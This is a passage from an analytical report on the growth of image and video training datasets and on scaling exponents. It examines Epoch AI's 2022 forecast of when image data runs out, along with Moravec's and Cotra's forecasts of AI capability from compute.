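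More data also did not reduce some biases. The models assigned the label "male" rather than "female" to about 85% of random ImageNet pictures, whatever the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full collection narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, but the evidence is thin. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between the best and worst income groups fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model but grew from 29.8 to 30.4 for the medium-sized one.

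Changing the mix of languages was a much easier way to help the rare ones, because it required no new pictures. The team trained another model in which each of the seven rarer languages made up 1% of the examples, so that Telugu came up about 28 times as often and Maori 1,000 times as often. This clearly improved results in those languages and made results in the others slightly worse. Showing rare hashtags more often had similarly helped Facebook's Instagram models.

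The team also used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs in which the text matched the picture well, and compared them with 5 billion random English pairs. Training on the filtered set gave better results on the common tests but worse results on cultural diversity. A second filter, trained on the raw web data, also worsened the diversity results. A filter learns what a good pair looks like from its own training data, so it may reject an accurate picture of something rare in that data. A forecaster who judges a filter by ImageNet accuracy alone will therefore overestimate how many images it can remove without loss.

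### Meta's 26 billion images and videos

Meta filtered much more heavily. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) report reducing over 100 billion images and videos from Facebook and Instagram to 26 billion. They call this the largest curated dataset for this kind of model. WebLI-100B is larger, but Google hardly curated it.

The exact size is unclear because Mishra and colleagues give two figures for the image set, 15 billion and 10 billion image-text pairs, and two for the videos, 10 billion and about 5 billion. The higher figures may add up sets from different stages of training. Besides the 10 billion images with captions, there were about 5 billion with hashtags, and there were two sets of 5 billion videos, one labelled with objects and one with actions. If the two video sets use largely the same videos, the number of different items is well below 26 billion. A historical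 record should probably list 10 to 15 billion images and count the videos separately.

Training had three stages. First the model saw a quarter of each picture and learned to fill in the rest, which needs no labels. Then it learned to predict hashtags, as Facebook's 2018 models had. Finally it learned to match pictures and videos with captions, using CLIP's method.

Balancing the subjects of the pictures raised accuracy more than removing mismatched pairs did. Mishra and colleagues looked for WordNet's concepts in the captions, then used fewer pictures of common concepts and repeated those of rare ones. In a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7%. In a separate experiment, removing pairs whose text didn't fit the picture, together with a change to the training method, added only about one point. The 7.3-point gain from balancing is ten times what Google's largest model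 gained on ImageNet from 90 billion extra images. But ImageNet's categories also come from WordNet, so balancing by WordNet's concepts may help more on that test than on others.

Meta's data helped most clearly on Meta's own material. In one test, models judged whether an Instagram video and an advertisement were about similar things. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect ranking 100. A medium-sized Xray-Visual model scored 67.0, while PE-L, a comparable earlier Meta model, scored 56.1. On a standard test of finding captions for photographs, PE-L was slightly ahead, at 75.9% to 73.2%. A model trained on Instagram posts will unsurprisingly do well on them, but the result shows that a public test can fail to measure most of what a new collection adds.

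### Choosing 161 million images from 2 billion

Some of the best vision models of the period were trained on far smaller collections. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) trained on 1.69 billion images selected from about 17 billion. LingBot-Vision, which the robotics company Robbyant released in July 2026, trained on 161 million selected from 2 billion. Both learn from images alone by self-distillation, the student-and-teacher method.

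Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, describe how they chose LingBot-Vision's images:

1. They gathered existing research datasets as seeds, including ImageNet, a collection of landmarks and about twenty smaller sets.
2. An older model, DINOv2, turned every picture in the seeds and in the pool of 2 billion into a list of numbers.
3. For each seed dataset, a program found pictures in the pool with similar numbers, then removed duplicates. This gave about 143 million images.
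4. They added some of the seed datasets whole, which brought in another 17 million or so.

The training method was also new. Ordinary self-distillation hides random patches of a picture from the student, which has to predict the teacher's output for them. Many patches show only sky or wall, so the student can predict the output for these from neighbouring patches. Fu and colleagues also hide every patch where the teacher detects an object's boundary, and train the student to predict where the boundary runs.

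They first tested this on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which kept the data constant. The typical error in estimating the distance to points in a room fell from 0.474 to 0.440 metres, and classification accuracy rose slightly. An unrelated update to the network accounted for half of the gain in classification accuracy, but only about a tenth of the reduction in distance error. When they hid the boundary patches without having the network predict the boundary's position, the results were no better than before.

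The next table compares the full-sized models on tests that Fu and colleagues ran or collected. In each test, the model stays frozen and only a simple final layer is trained for the task. SigLIP 2 is a Google model from the family trained on the original WebLI. Lower scores are better on the depth test, and 100 is a perfect score for outlining objects.

| Model | Parameters | Different images | ImageNet accuracy | Depth error indoors | Outlining objects (ADE20K) |
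|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1 billion | 142 million | 87.0% | 0.372 m | 49.5 |
| LingBot-Vision | 1 billion | 161 million | 86.3% | 0.296 m | 53.5 |
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 1.69 billion | 87.9% | 0.309 m | 55.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 1 billion | about 10 billion | 87.3% | 0.494 m | 42.7 |

The number of training images is a very poor guide to these scores. SigLIP 2 was trained on about 60 times as many images as LingBot-Vision but was much worse at judging depth and outlining objects. Captions usually describe a whole picture, so training on them does little to teach a model exactly where things are. LingBot-Vision's depth error was 20% lower than DINOv2's, although the two models had almost the same number of parameters and training images. Fu and colleagues credit the training method for their results, and the ImageNet experiment supports this explanation.

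LingBot-Vision also needed less training. Multiplying the number of steps by the images per step gives a total of about 1.5 billion images, counting repeats, compared with 4.6 billion for DINOv3. On average, LingBot-Vision was trained on each image in its dataset nearly ten times, compared with fewer than three for DINOv3. Longer training doesn't always improve such models. Their descriptions of individual image patches can get worse while their overall accuracy is still rising, so both teams added a corrective stage late in training.

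The small collection depended on larger ones, though. Fu and colleagues chose it from 2 billion raw images, using a model whose own training set came from a pool of 1.2 billion. Their seeds also included ADE20K and the indoor depth dataset, both of which appear in the table, so the search favoured pictures that resemble those in the tests. This doesn't make the results invalid, as DINOv2 used much the same selection method, but the model might do less well on pictures unlike any of the seeds.

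Xray-Visual and LingBot-Vision can only be compared indirectly, through DINOv3. Mishra and colleagues report 89.3% on ImageNet for Xray-Visual's image model and 88.4% for DINOv3. They give 88.1% for DINOv3 in another comparison, and Fu and colleagues measured 87.9%, so differences in testing alone could produce gaps of half a point. Taken at face value, the results put Xray-Visual about 0.9 points above DINOv3 and LingBot-Vision about 1.6 points below it. Xray-Visual's 2.5-point lead over LingBot-Vision came with 60 to 90 times as many images, twice as many parameters and the use of captions.

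The best models now get almost the same score on ImageNet. Mishra and colleagues list a score of 89.0%, measured with a slightly different procedure, for the model that Zhai and colleagues trained on JFT-3B in 2021. Scores still differ on harder tests such as ObjectNet, a set of images of everyday objects in unusual positions, where Xray-Visual got 83.8%, DINOv3 79.0% and SigLIP 2 78.6%.

### The move to video

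Unlike a photograph, video shows how things move and what happens next. This matters for robots and explains much of the interest in "world models", which predict how a scene will change. Video is also plentiful, whereas good text is close to running out, according to *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is one of the best-known models of this kind. It learns by predicting a summary of the hidden parts of a video. The summary is a list of numbers produced by another copy of the network, so the model doesn't have to predict details such as the exact position of every leaf. Mishra and colleagues say their "close to" 10 million hours of video is ten times what V-JEPA used, which implies that V-JEPA used about a million hours.

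Converting hours of video into a number of images isn't straightforward, so the table gives several sizes for Meta's video collection. These use the higher of the two figures for the number of videos.

| Unit | Size |
|---|---|
| Videos | 10 billion |
| Hours | 10 million |
| Frames, at one per second | 36 billion |
| Frames, at 30 per second | 1.08 trillion |

The largest of these numbers is 108 times the smallest count of pictures or videos, and none is the right one. Counting every frame greatly exaggerates the variety, because consecutive frames are almost identical, while counting one per video ignores the movement, which is the point of using video. Taking one frame per second, as Tong and colleagues did in their experiments, is a compromise that works better for a slow walk through a house than for a tennis match. Dividing the total hours by the number of videos gives an average length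 of 3.6 seconds, which is very short for Instagram videos, so perhaps the training used only a brief clip from each, or one of the totals is wrong.

For these reasons, video doesn't belong in the same series as image datasets. If each frame counted as an image, V-JEPA 2's million hours of video, at 30 frames a second, would add 108 billion images to the series for 2025. That is slightly more than WebLI-100B, although the two collections have little in common.

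It isn't yet clear how much video improves a model's understanding of still images. Xray-Visual's combined image and video model scored 88.1% on ImageNet, 1.2 points less than the version trained on images alone. On Kinetics, a test of naming the action in a short clip, the combined model scored 78.1%, while DINOv3, which learned from still images, scored about 70%. Mishra and colleagues found that training on both images and video gave better results on video than training on video alone.

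Video training had no such advantage for tracking an object from frame to frame. Fu and colleagues gave each model the outline of an object in the first frame and measured how well the model's features could track that outline. On one standard set of videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 52.5 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, scored 68.1. LingBot-Vision and DINOv3, which had not trained on video, scored 70.0 and 71.1. The improvement from V-JEPA 2 to V-JEPA 2.1 was even larger on ADE20K, where the score rose from 24.4 to 47.8 for models of the same size. Fu and colleagues attributed the improvement to refinements in the method.

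Tong and colleagues trained a model from scratch on video and text, and it predicted new text about as well as a model trained on the text alone. They also tested whether a model could predict what a camera would see after moving in a given direction. The model learned to do this mostly from general training on video and other data, and needed relatively little specialised navigation footage.

### How much data goes with more compute

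Someone with a larger compute budget can spend it on a larger model or on more data. Tong and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, measured the best split for a model that both writes text and generates pictures. They used a method developed for language models:

1. They fixed a compute budget, C.
2. They trained models of several sizes within that budget. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the small unit into which the model divides its data, so C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A larger model therefore gets fewer tokens.
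3. They measured each model's error on text and pictures kept out of training, and fitted a U-shaped curve to find the size with the lowest error.
4. They repeated this for other budgets and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the results.

Along the line, the best model size is proportional to C^a and the best amount of data to C^b. Since N × D must grow in proportion to C, a and b add up to 1. Tong and colleagues repeated the analysis for "mixture-of-experts" models, which have many alternative groups of parameters and use only a few for each token.

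| Model and data | b (data) | a (model size) | Data needed for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, language | 0.53 | 0.47 | 11 times |
| Standard, vision | 0.63 | 0.37 | 18 times |
| Mixture-of-experts, language | 0.59 | 0.41 | 15 times |
| Mixture-of-experts, vision | 0.64 | 0.36 | 19 times |

The square-root rule that Villalobos and colleagues used would give 10 times as much data in every row. That is close to the result for language in a standard model, but only a little over half the result for vision.

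The difference creates a problem for a model that learns from both. Combining the two exponents shows that the best amount of data grows as N^1.70 for vision and N^1.13 for language. A model 100 times larger would therefore need a ratio of visual data to text about 14 times as high. The gap is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, which is one reason Tong and colleagues recommend them.

These exponents rest on limited evidence. The vision result measures how well the model removes artificial noise from pictures, which is how it learns to generate them, and doesn't directly measure how well it recognises objects. A generator has to get textures and shapes right, so it may well benefit from more data for longer than a classifier does. The pictures also passed through a frozen copy of SigLIP 2 first, and the calculation leaves out the billions of images used to train that model. Tong and colleagues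 compared models at budgets of up to about 10^21 operations, roughly 2,000 times AlexNet's training compute but far below that of the largest recent systems. Small errors in an exponent also have large effects over a wide range of compute. Over a millionfold increase, an exponent of 0.63 implies four times as much data as one of 0.53.

The exponents also don't directly predict dataset size, because D counts all the tokens a model processes, including repeats. At 256 tokens per image, 100 billion visual tokens are about 390 million image views, which could be 390 million different images or 39 million shown ten times each. LingBot-Vision did well with nearly ten passes through its images, and WebLI's largest model lost only 0.7 points on ImageNet when it made ten passes through 10 billion images instead of one through 100 billion. A developer who needs 18 times as much visual data can supply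 part of it by repeating images, and how much depends on the task.

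## Forecasting the size of image datasets: the 2022 projection and its outcome

In October 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that image datasets would keep growing by 18% to 31% a year and would use up the world's stock of images between 2030 and 2060. At that rate, the largest dataset would have held about 5 billion images by February 2025. That month, Google reported one of 100 billion. The forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was out of date, and partly because its growth rate described typical models, while the largest datasets were growing much faster.

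### How Epoch AI measured the trend

Epoch AI started from a database of more than 200 notable machine-learning models, 55 of them in vision. A model qualified if its paper had over 1,000 citations, or if it advanced the state of the art, had indisputable historical importance, or had been deployed in an important setting. The researchers recorded how many different images each vision model had trained on, from about 2,000 to 3 billion, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those numbers over time. The slope was 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.11.

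The narrow interval makes growth look steadier than it was. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 trained on MNIST or ImageNet, so two datasets largely determine the middle of the line. From MNIST's 60,000 training images in 1998 to the ImageNet contest's 1.26 million in 2010, size grew by 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. But every later model that reuses an old dataset flattens the line. Adding a 2016 model trained on the contest's 1.28 million images to these two points lowers the best-fitting slope to 0.08. Researchers kept using these datasets mostly to compare their results with earlier ones, so many of the points are poor evidence of how much data researchers could have obtained.

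Epoch AI also put text-to-image generators in a separate category, which had only ten models. Their datasets reached 4 billion data points and grew by 0.43 orders of magnitude a year (with a wide interval, 0.17 to 0.64). Including them with the vision models would have raised the maximum dataset size and probably the growth rate.

The bigger problem is that a line fitted to all 55 models tracks dataset size for the typical notable model, and the largest datasets can grow at a very different rate. Epoch AI had noticed the few very large datasets that appeared after 2016, but thought it was too early to tell whether they would change the trend.

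### Hardware prices and the fitted slope

Between 1985 and 2015, disk prices fell about two and a half times as fast as vision datasets grew, so storage was probably not the main limit on dataset size. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), a survey, lists storage among the differences between vision and language. It compares the 45 terabytes of text behind the language model GPT-3 with the hundreds of gigabytes that ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures take up. Pictures need far more space per item, but even 45 terabytes of disk cost only about $1,600 at 2015 prices.

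The falling price of computing fits the slope better. If that price fell by 37% a year, or 0.20 orders of magnitude, a fixed budget would buy 0.20 orders of magnitude more training compute each year. Under the square-root rule, the best dataset size would grow half as fast, at 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. That is almost the fitted rate, but I would not call it an explanation of the trend, because budgets rose steeply after 2010 and nobody in the 1990s chose dataset sizes by such a rule.

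The cost of labels explains more of the history, since the largest datasets began to grow quickly only when companies stopped paying for labels. Wang and colleagues say that the cost of human annotation also kept early caption datasets, such as COCO Captions, from growing further.

Once labels were nearly free, hardware became an obstacle again, this time because of its memory rather than its price. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes BASIC, a Google model trained on 6.6 billion image-text pairs with CLIP's method. The main difficulty was fitting the training into the accelerators' memory. BASIC's batches had 65,536 pairs, and they couldn't simply be split into independent pieces because CLIP's method compares every image in a batch with every caption. The team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them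 when needed, which took more computation.

### The estimated stock of images

To work out when datasets would run out of new images, Villalobos and colleagues needed an estimate of how many images exist. They built it from rough figures for the large platforms:

1. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video a minute. Counting each second as one image, and assuming that 10% to 50% of the hours contain usable pictures, they got 120 to 620 billion images for 2022. (An upload rate of 500 hours gives only 95 to 470 billion, so they may have used a higher one.)
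2. In 2015, people shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook. Villalobos and colleagues raised this to between 5 and 20 billion for 2022, then divided by 5 to 15 because people share the same picture repeatedly. That gave 170 billion to 1 trillion different images a year.
3. They added the two figures, assumed that yearly production had grown in proportion to the number of internet users, and summed it over the years.

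They also made a second estimate from a market-research figure of 50 to 200 billion images in 2022.

The paper's table gives a median stock of 4.36 trillion images, growing by about 8% a year. The median is below the stated interval of 8.11 to 23 trillion, almost certainly because of a misprint. The lower bound should probably be 0.811 trillion. When uncertainty is multiplicative, the median should be near the geometric mean of the interval's ends, and √(0.811 × 23) is 4.3. If so, the stock is much less certain than it looks, because the ends of the interval differ by a factor of 28 instead of 3.

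In a summary of the paper, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the team says it spent less time on images than on text and that the image figures are best read as lower bounds. But the figures include pictures sent through WhatsApp and Snapchat, most of which nobody outside those companies can collect. The method also never subtracts images that disappear after being posted. The paper's 2024 revision cites estimates that 2% to 16% of web links break each year, and a loss of about 8% of images a year would stop the stock from growing.

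### When datasets would overtake the stock

If datasets grow faster than the stock, the number of years until they meet is

years = ln(stock / dataset) / ln(dataset growth factor / stock growth factor)

The stock of 4.36 trillion images was 1,453 times the size of the largest dataset, which had 3 billion. If datasets grow by 22% a year, the middle of the forecast, and the stock grows by 8%, this ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.22 / 1.08 = 1.13 each year. The largest dataset would then match the stock after ln(1,453) / ln(1.13) = 7.28 / 0.122, or about 60 years. In the table, the count starts in October 2022.

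| Stock | Dataset growth a year | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.36 trillion, growing 8% a year | 18% | 82 | 2105 |
| 4.36 trillion, growing 8% a year | 22% | 60 | 2082 |
| 4.36 trillion, growing 8% a year | 31% | 38 | 2060 |
| 4.36 trillion, not growing | 22% | 37 | 2059 |
| 0.811 trillion, growing 8% a year | 31% | 29 | 2051 |

The paper's own dates are much earlier. Its projection from historical growth has a median of 2046 and a 90% interval of 2037 to 2063. Its projection from training compute has a median of late 2038 and an interval of 2032 to 2050. The headline range of 2030 to 2060 roughly covers both.

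The compute-based method explains only a small part of the gap. It moves the median from 2046 to 2038, but the other 36 years, from 2046 to 2082, arise within the historical method alone. To reach the size of the stock in 2046, datasets would have to grow by 48% a year, well above the stated range. Even the smallest stock combined with the fastest growth gives 2051. Forecasters who cite 2046 should therefore know that they can't reproduce it from the printed inputs.

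In its summary, the team called the assumptions behind the dates unrealistic because they rule out major improvements in data efficiency. It put the chance that a shortage of data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

### How the forecast did

At the forecast rates, datasets would have grown from 3 billion images in October 2022 to between 4.4 billion (at 18% a year) and 5.6 billion (at 31%) by February 2025. Google trained models in a single pass over WebLI-100B, which has 100 billion images, 18 to 23 times as many. At those rates, datasets would not have reached that size until between 2035 and 2044.

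The forecast's baseline was already too low, because BASIC's dataset of 6.6 billion image-text pairs dates from November 2021, almost a year before the forecast. About 5 billion of the pairs came from JFT, which Google had kept expanding, and the rest came from an earlier collection of web images with captions.

Google's original WebLI is a less clear case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PaLI*, described it in September 2022, a month before the forecast. It had 10 billion images, with 12 billion pieces of alt-text and another 29 billion pairs in which a program had read the writing in the picture. But they kept only the best-scoring 10% of the image-text pairs, about 1 billion, to train their model, PaLI. With data for other tasks, the training mixture came to 1.6 billion examples, each used once. WebLI had passed the 3-billion baseline as a collection, but PaLI's own training mixture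 had not. (Google had pre-trained the vision part of PaLI separately, so a full count would be higher.)

Chen and colleagues also list three competing models, each trained on 1.8 to 2.3 billion examples. Three billion was therefore a reasonable figure for a very large training set in 2022, though not for the largest.

The forecast is still too low with the corrected baseline. Growth of 0.09 orders of magnitude a year from BASIC's 6.6 billion images gives 13 billion by February 2025, about an eighth the size of WebLI-100B. The next table shows how fast the largest datasets grew up to WebLI-100B, from different starting points.

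| Starting point | Images | Growth to February 2025, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images, 2008 | 79 million | 0.19 |
| JFT-300M, July 2017 | 300 million | 0.33 |
| Instagram, May 2018 | 3.5 billion | 0.22 |
| BASIC, November 2021 | 6.6 billion | 0.36 |
| WebLI, September 2022 | 10 billion | 0.41 |

Every rate is at least twice the fitted 0.09. The rates also vary a lot, because a few companies set the record in large jumps. Wang and colleagues say the largest reported datasets had levelled off at around 10 billion before theirs. In January 2025, the forecast would have been wrong by only a factor of about two, and a forecaster who had started from WebLI's 10 billion would have predicted too much growth.

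WebLI-100B was also an experiment to test whether so many images were useful, and other leading models of the period trained on far fewer. The fitted rate may still be about right for typical models, but it was wrong for predicting the largest dataset size, and so for predicting when the supply of images would run out.

### Projecting from training compute

Villalobos and colleagues had warned in their summary that extending the historical trend was likely to mislead, because an abnormally large increase in compute had supported it. This suggests they worried about overestimating future growth. But image datasets grew far faster than the trend implied, and the paper's compute-based method would have come closer.

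That method's forecast depends heavily on the exponent that links data to compute. If training compute grows 4.4 times a year and data grows with the square root of compute, datasets grow by a factor of 4.4^0.5, or 2.1, each year. With Tong and colleagues' exponent of 0.63 for vision, the factor is 4.4^0.63, or 2.5. Over ten years, datasets grow 1,600-fold under the first rule and 11,000-fold under the second. The table applies each rule from three starting points.

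| Predicted images in February 2025 | From 3 billion, October 2022 | From 6.6 billion, November 2021 | From 10 billion, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate, 0.09 | 4.9 billion | 13 billion | 17 billion |
| Compute, exponent 0.5 | 17 billion | 73 billion | 60 billion |
| Compute, exponent 0.63 | 26 billion | 137 billion | 95 billion |

The last figure is very close to the actual 100 billion, mostly by luck. Google chose a round tenfold increase for its experiment, and the models it trained were fairly small. The exponents are also based on image counts that include repeats.

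The right exponent is still in doubt. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) fits a curve in which error falls with model size at a rate α and with data at a rate β. The best amount of data for a given amount of compute then grows as compute to the power α / (α + β). For audio, α is 0.32 and β is 0.52, so the exponent is 0.38. For vision, the two rates are nearly equal, so the exponent is 0.50, as the 2022 forecast assumed. The vision estimate comes from mixture-of-experts models, for which Tong and colleagues found 0.64.

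Neither exponent predicts what developers will do. Tong and colleagues calculate that a trillion-parameter model would need more visual data, and more compute to process it, than language models currently use, so a company might reasonably settle for less than the ideal amount.

### The 2024 revision and newer estimates

When Villalobos and colleagues revised the paper in 2024, they dropped the exhaustion date for images and focused on text. They explain that the most advanced models train mainly on text, and that text is more likely to run short because images and video are easier to produce. For example, manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously, they would produce around 1,000 times as much video in a year as the web now holds, though most of it would be of little use for training.

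The text forecasts were tested sooner than the image forecasts. In 2022 the team expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, with an interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. The revision moved the date to about 2028. Carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and papers, which increased the estimated stock fivefold, and training on the same text several times had worked well, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five. The estimated growth rate for language datasets also rose, from 0.22 orders of magnitude a year in the 2022 fit to 0.38 in a new fit to about 80 large language models. Similarly restricting the vision fit to recent, large models would probably have raised its estimate of 0.09 as well.

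The revision includes rough new estimates of the stock of images and video, without uncertainty ranges. It expresses them as an equivalent amount of text, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens.

| Type | Published estimate | Equivalent at 30 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 trillion tokens | 10 trillion images |
| Video | 1,350 trillion tokens | 45 trillion seconds |

The image figure is more than twice the 2022 median, but it is based on the number of photographs people take, including those that never leave their phones. The video figure seems too low given the paper's inputs. YouTube receives nearly 1 trillion seconds of video a year, and the paper assumes ten years of uploads at that rate and that YouTube holds 7% of all online video. These inputs give about 135 trillion seconds, three times the published figure.

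The video stock is also hard to compare with the size of a training set because it is measured in seconds. Our World in Data notes in its description of Epoch AI's data that the size of a video dataset may instead be a number of clips.

Starting again from WebLI-100B and a stock of 10 trillion images that grows by 8% a year, the formula predicts that datasets will reach the size of the stock in about 2062 if they grow by 22% a year, and in 2032 if they grow 2.1 times a year. Adding 45 trillion seconds of video to the stock delays the first date by 14 years but the second by less than three. If only a tenth of the images were good enough to use, as Chen and colleagues judged for WebLI, the first date would be 19 years earlier and the second three and a half years earlier. At the faster rate, even large errors in the estimated stock have little effect on the date, which depends mostly on whether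 anyone will keep doubling the size of image datasets every year. Google's experiment gives companies little reason to do so, because the last 90 billion images barely improved results on the common tests.

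## Forecasting capability from data and hardware

Most people care about a dataset's size only because it might indicate what a model trained on it can do. Forecasters have been trying to predict capability from inputs since at least the 1970s, and one of the first to publish his calculations was a computer vision researcher.

### The eye and the PDP-10

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford, was trying to make a computer judge depth from pairs of pictures, and found the machine hopelessly slow. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, worked out how slow by comparing the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, with human eyesight:

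1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres and the eye handles about ten images a second, so he treated it as a million-pixel camera taking ten pictures a second.
2. The part of the brain that handles vision is about 1,000 times as thick as a layer of neurons that does one simple operation, such as finding edges. He therefore assumed that it applies 1,000 such operations to every image.
3. That makes 1 million × 1,000 × 10, or 10 billion pixel operations a second.
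4. The PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which is a little over 6,000 pixels a second.
5. Dividing one by the other, human vision was about 1.6 million times as fast.

A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain, also came to roughly a million PDP-10s, and he used that figure for human intelligence as a whole.

He estimated a date from the price of transistors, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, or 37% a year. He expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that. A machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in parts, so a million of them would cost $1 billion in 1976. By 1986 they would cost $1 million, which would put "human equivalence within reach".

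By his later account, a workstation of about that power cost $10,000 in the mid-1980s, so $1 million bought about 100 of them instead of a million. His starting price was too low because it covered a processor and memory bought in bulk rather than a complete computer. He had also assumed that prices, which had been falling at a steady rate, were about to fall faster. At the old rate, they would have fallen only a hundredfold in ten years.

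Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy (1976), doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power. He also pointed out that a slow computer can still finish a calculation, given enough time. On Moravec's figures, applying all 1,000 operations to one large picture would take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, so researchers should already have been able to demonstrate the brute-force approach if it worked.

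AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, provides a test of this argument. Training it took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations over 108 million images, counting repeats, or 4.4 billion operations per image. Roughly a third of those operations produce an answer, and the rest work out how to correct the network. At a million operations a second, about the speed of a PDP-10, AlexNet would need 24 minutes to classify a photograph, ignoring the shortage of memory. McCarthy was therefore right that a 1970s computer could have demonstrated fairly good vision, if anyone had known which operations to apply. But finding those operations by training, as AlexNet did, would have taken the same machine about 15,000 years and required 1.28 million labelled photographs. Moravec's estimate included the computation needed to run a vision system but not the computation needed to train one.

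### The forecast of 1998

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) recalculated the computing power needed to match the brain using only the retina, whose function is better understood than the rest of the brain's. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions a second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

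The scaling from retina to brain is rough. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At those dimensions the brain would be 30,000 times as large, so his ratio of 100,000 requires a smaller retina. He supports the result by comparing it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison is hardly an independent check.

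A threefold error moves the predicted date by only about a year and a half, because computers were doubling in power every year or so.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates had changed over thirty years. The table adds the 1976 essay.

| When he made it | Operations a second needed | Machine | Hardware ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
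| 1976 | about 10^12 | $1 million of processors | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | Not stated | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The forecast date moved by about 40 years in the first decade or so. It has hardly moved since, partly by luck. Between the last two rows, he raised the computing requirement tenfold and cut the price he assumed for the machine tenfold. Both changes would have made the date later, but computers had been improving faster than he expected.

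The 1998 prediction about processors was good. At HumanProgress' price of $0.03 per gigaflop in late 2017, 10^14 operations a second cost about $3,000. If prices kept falling by 37% a year, the cost reached $1,000 in about 2020. (An instruction on a 1990s processor is not quite the same as an arithmetic operation on a graphics chip, but the difference is small on this scale.)

Moravec's prediction about memory failed. He argued that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and that the brain did too, so a machine to match it would need 100 terabytes. AlexNet's graphics chips already fell short of that ratio by a factor of about 500. At the contract price of September 2026, 100 terabytes of memory chips would cost about $2.4 million.

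A cheap machine of the right speed doesn't behave like a person, and Moravec hadn't said that it would immediately. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap. He also foresaw that models would be trained and run on different machines. Large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large training sets, and manufacturers would copy the results into each robot. Such a computer would do 10^17 operations a second, and at full speed could have trained the language model GPT-3 in about 36 days. But Moravec mentioned factory training only in passing, and he didn't consider the computation needed for training when he estimated the date.

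He also described a problem with forecasting from prices. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Research money had become scarcer and was shared among more groups, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A forecast from prices alone would have been far too optimistic for those thirty years, and too pessimistic after 2010 because spending on training rose much faster than prices fell.

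### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known modern forecast of this kind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Like Moravec, she began with the brain, but she estimated the compute needed for training:

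training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it processes about as much as a person does in a second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. H is the "horizon length", the number of subjective seconds the model has to run before there is feedback on whether it did well.

Her central estimate for F was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because she thought human designs would be less efficient than evolution's. Based on existing networks, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. To estimate how much data it would need, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, based largely on experiments with language models. With an exponent of 0.8, doubling the number of parameters raises the data requirement by 74%.

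She gives the example of a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations a subjective second and a horizon of one hour:

- 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 is about 65 billion data points.
- Each takes 3,600 × 10^11, or 3.6 × 10^14 operations.
- The total is about 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million at 10^17 operations per dollar.

(The printed calculation puts 10^11 in place of the number of parameters, but the printed answer matches 3 billion.)

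The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that has to learn how to learn, as people do, might need months of experience before anyone can tell whether a change has helped. The table shows how much the horizon length matters. She also considered three biological comparisons besides the horizons.

| Comparison | What it assumes | Median training compute |
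|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child's brain over about 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 |
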